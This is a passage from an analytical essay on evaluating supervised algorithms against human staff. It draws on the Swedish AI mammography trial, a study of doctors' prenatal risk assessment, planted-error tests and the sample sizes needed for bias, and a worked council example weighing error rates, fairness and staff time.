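Suppose the algorithm gets exactly the same results as either doctor when it is set to be as cautious as that doctor. It is then no better than they are at recognising a risky pregnancy. It beats their average only because it applies one threshold to everyone, while the doctors use two. The extra 7 percentage points are a real benefit of consistency, but the clinic could get the same benefit by having both doctors agree on a threshold.

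Feng and colleagues compare the algorithm with each doctor separately and replace only the doctors it clearly outperforms. They used records from a free health programme in China for couples planning a pregnancy. Their algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors with 95% certainty. On a separate set of cases, replacing those doctors with the algorithm and keeping the rest raised the detection rate for risky pregnancies by 46.6% and cut the false alarm rate by 10.1%.

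Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. The median doctor in the study had made only about 400 diagnoses. If 20 of those pregnancies were risky and the doctor caught 10, the doctor's true success rate could be from about 30% to 70%. Feng and colleagues also assume that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient, so a doctor who has good reasons to be more careful with some patients could look worse than they are. The algorithm in this study replaced doctors, so to find out whose work improves with a supervised algorithm, an employer would have to measure each person with and without it.

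Comparing a tool with the best member of staff makes sense if that person could take on all the cases or train the others to do as well. If neither is possible, rejecting the tool because that person outperforms it would leave most cases with colleagues who may do worse than the tool.

Claims that software has reached "human level" often do not specify which humans. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that many comparisons use graduate students, colleagues or online workers because they are easy to recruit. Reviews of such comparisons have also found small samples, different test questions for people and software, and no estimate of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues propose measuring AI against the world's population, using a language model to estimate how people outside the sample would perform. That may help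 track AI's general progress, but a department choosing a consultation tool needs results from the officials or contractors who would otherwise do the analysis.

### Testing supervision as staff will do it

The people in the comparison group should work without seeing the algorithm's answers, which would anchor their own judgements. In the Swedish trial, the AI never analysed the control group's scans. Biopsies and the cancer registry showed who had cancer, so the scoring did not depend on the AI's output or the radiologists' judgement.

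Many tasks have no definitive test, such as a biopsy, to establish the correct answer. A department testing a consultation tool could give the same replies to two teams, only one of which uses the tool. Where the teams' labels differ, independent judges could choose the better set without knowing which team produced it.

Supervisors should see whatever they would see in practice, because hiding any of it would test a different system. The Swedish researchers showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping they would look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

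Supervisors also need a realistic workload. The Swedish radiologists were doing their ordinary screening work, and the researchers counted every woman in her original group, including 342 whose scans the software failed to analyse, so the result includes the effect of ordinary software failures. The radiologists were also willing to overrule the AI. They were told to recall women in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but recalled only 38.9% of those the AI put in that category.

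Tests should run long enough for people to get used to the tool. Among the first 80,000 women in one trial, radiologists with AI found 20% more cancers than those without it. By the end of the trial, the figure was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use and trust the AI, though some of the change could be chance. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much.

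#### The algorithm by itself

An organisation also needs to know how well the algorithm does alone, to see what the supervisors add. It can often measure this by recording the algorithm's answers before anyone changes them, without letting the algorithm decide anything. When the right answer becomes known only for some cases, the method Ben-Michael and colleagues used for bail decisions can still give a range for the algorithm's performance.

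The Swedish trial had no group in which AI worked alone, but its early results suggest where supervision helped least. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had a risk score of 7 or below, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Reading these women's scans at 50 an hour would take about 600 hours, or 100 hours for each cancer found. A health service might decide that this is worthwhile, or that radiologists could find more cancers by spending the time elsewhere. Some of the six women might also have sought help without screening, since radiologists recalled some low-risk women because of symptoms such as a lump.

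AI alone may already be good enough for some screening. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists.

#### Planted errors

A manager can follow Neely's suggestion and slip known errors into the reviewers' work. Suppose the manager plants 100 and the reviewers catch 60. They probably catch between 50% and 69% of such errors in general. If they also corrected 300 of the algorithm's own mistakes over the same period, the manager can estimate how many they missed:

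total mistakes ≈ 300 / 0.6 = 500, so about 200 got through

Planting errors in a test works only if they are as hard to spot as the real ones. The algorithm's known past mistakes may be too easy, because they are mostly the ones somebody noticed. Mistakes discovered only later are better. In earlier studies of breast screening, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. A hospital could include such scans in a test list.

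A manager should also include test cases with answers that look odd but are right, to see how often reviewers overrule those answers. Someone must remove all the test cases before they affect a patient, an applicant or the published results.

### Enough cases from each group

A test of bias needs many more cases than a test of average quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in error rates between two groups, an evaluator needs roughly this many cases from each:

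cases per group ≈ 16 × error rate × (1 − error rate) / gap²

To detect a gap of five percentage points when the average error rate is 12.5%, a comparison needs 16 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.05², or 700, cases per group.

Relative bias is harder to measure because the evaluator has to compare the gap between groups under unaided people with the gap under the supervised algorithm. If each method handles different cases, detecting a five-point difference between the gaps takes about 1,400 cases for each combination of group and method, or 5,600 in total. If one group accounts for 5% of cases, a simple random sample would need 28,000 cases for each method to include 1,400 from that group. Sampling the smaller group more heavily requires far fewer cases.

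Even the Swedish trial was too small to answer some of these questions. Hernström and colleagues say that up to 35% of the population invited was of immigrant background, although the trial did not record ethnicity. If that share applied to the 420 cancers in the AI group, about 147 would be in women of immigrant background. Detecting a ten-point gap in the share of cancers found would take about 250 cancers in each group being compared. The trial could therefore easily have missed a gap larger than the overall improvement from AI. England's trial, with more than six times as many women, could detect such gaps much better if it records the information needed to compare groups.

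### When the criteria conflict

AI-supported screening did at least as well as double reading on almost every measure in the Swedish study, which made the decision fairly easy. Other tools save time but make more mistakes, or make fewer mistakes but widen the gap between groups.

Suppose a council decides 10,000 applications a year for disabled parking permits. It tests three ways of supervising the same algorithm:

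| | Wrong decisions | Gap in error rates between two groups | Same answer when decided twice | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff | 10% | 2 points | 84% | 5,000 |
| Staff check every case | 8% | 2 points | 87% | 4,500 |
| Staff check the most doubtful half | 9% | 3 points | 91% | 2,500 |
| Staff check a random tenth | 12% | 5 points | 96% | 700 |

The council accepts only an option that is at least as good as unaided staff on every criterion, and checking every case is the only one that qualifies.

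The council first decides that no more than 10% of decisions may be wrong and that the gap may not exceed 3 points. It then chooses the quickest option that meets both limits, which is checking the most doubtful half.

The council combines the measures into one weighted score by putting a price on each: £30 for an hour of staff time, £50 for a wrong decision, £10,000 for each point of the gap and £1,000 for each percentage point of inconsistency. It then chooses the option with the lowest total cost.

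- Unaided staff: £236,000
- Check every case: £208,000
- Check the most doubtful half: £159,000
- Check a random tenth: **£135,000**

So the council could justify any of the three by choosing a rule after seeing the results. It should choose the rule first and publish it.

The weighted score is the most flexible rule, but it depends heavily on prices that are hard to defend. If a wrong decision costs more than £130, the best option is to check half the cases, and above £540 it is to check every case. A person who can't leave the house without a permit would probably put the cost far higher than £50. Enough saved hours can also outweigh almost any amount of unfairness, unless the price set on unfairness is very high.

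A no-loss rule protects people from being worse off on any measured criterion, but it can reject a large improvement on one criterion because of a small loss on another. Checking half of the cases would save another 2,000 hours a year, which the council could spend on appeals. The rule is also hard to satisfy because every measurement is uncertain. If a tool is good enough on all four criteria, and each of four independent tests has an 80% chance of confirming it, the tool has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four. The council would need large samples and a sensible margin for each criterion.

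A floor works better for most public decisions, because no amount of saved time can justify errors or unfairness beyond a limit that the council has to defend openly. The Swedish trial's margin for interval cancers worked in much the same way. But a floor doesn't reward doing better than the minimum. Under the council's rule, a tool that got 10% of decisions wrong would beat one that got 2% wrong if it saved one more hour. The council could avoid this by using a weighted score to choose among the options that meet the floor.

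### Why approval should lapse

The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of its AI software on scans from 2021 and 2022. The final results did not appear until January 2026 because the researchers had to wait to see who developed cancer. A supplier could release several new versions in that time.

Lång and colleagues kept the trial's scans so that researchers could run later versions of the algorithm on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. They also say that any hospital using AI needs to monitor the AI's performance. Rerunning stored scans is a quick way to spot a bad update, but it tests only the algorithm. Radiologists might respond differently to the new version's scores, and stored scans will not show the effect of a new scanner or a change in who comes for screening.

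Supervisors also change over time. Experienced staff leave, new staff arrive who have never done the job unaided, and people who have seen thousands of correct answers may check less carefully. An approval could therefore last for a fixed period, such as a year, and end sooner if the supplier replaces the model or the organisation cuts the time for checking. Renewing it would require new evidence of how well the algorithm and its supervisors perform together.

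That evidence becomes hard to get once everyone uses the tool, because there are no unaided people left to compare it with. An organisation can prevent this by holding back a random share of cases for people to decide without the tool. If staff picked the cases, they might keep the easy ones.

Suppose the parking council chooses to check half of the cases and holds back 5% of applications, or 500 a year. On the figures above, holding these back would take 125 extra staff hours and lead to about five more wrong decisions. If independent reviewers then assessed those 500 decisions and 500 made with the tool, they would have about an 80% chance of noticing if the tool's error rate had risen to 16%. They would probably miss a rise to 11%, so to detect one the council would need to combine several years' results or hold back more cases.

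Giving some applicants a method that the council believes is worse may seem unfair. The council can reduce the harm by having staff record their own decision, then look at the algorithm's answer before telling the applicant the result. A second person could settle any disagreement. The council could still use the recorded decisions to measure how unaided staff perform, and applicants would benefit from both the staff's judgment and the algorithm's.

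However, staff who work without the tool only one day in twenty may gradually lose their skill. If their error rate rises from 10% to 14% while the tool's stays at 9%, the tool's advantage grows from one percentage point to five, even though its decisions have not improved. The council should therefore keep the results from its original test and compare the tool with those as well.
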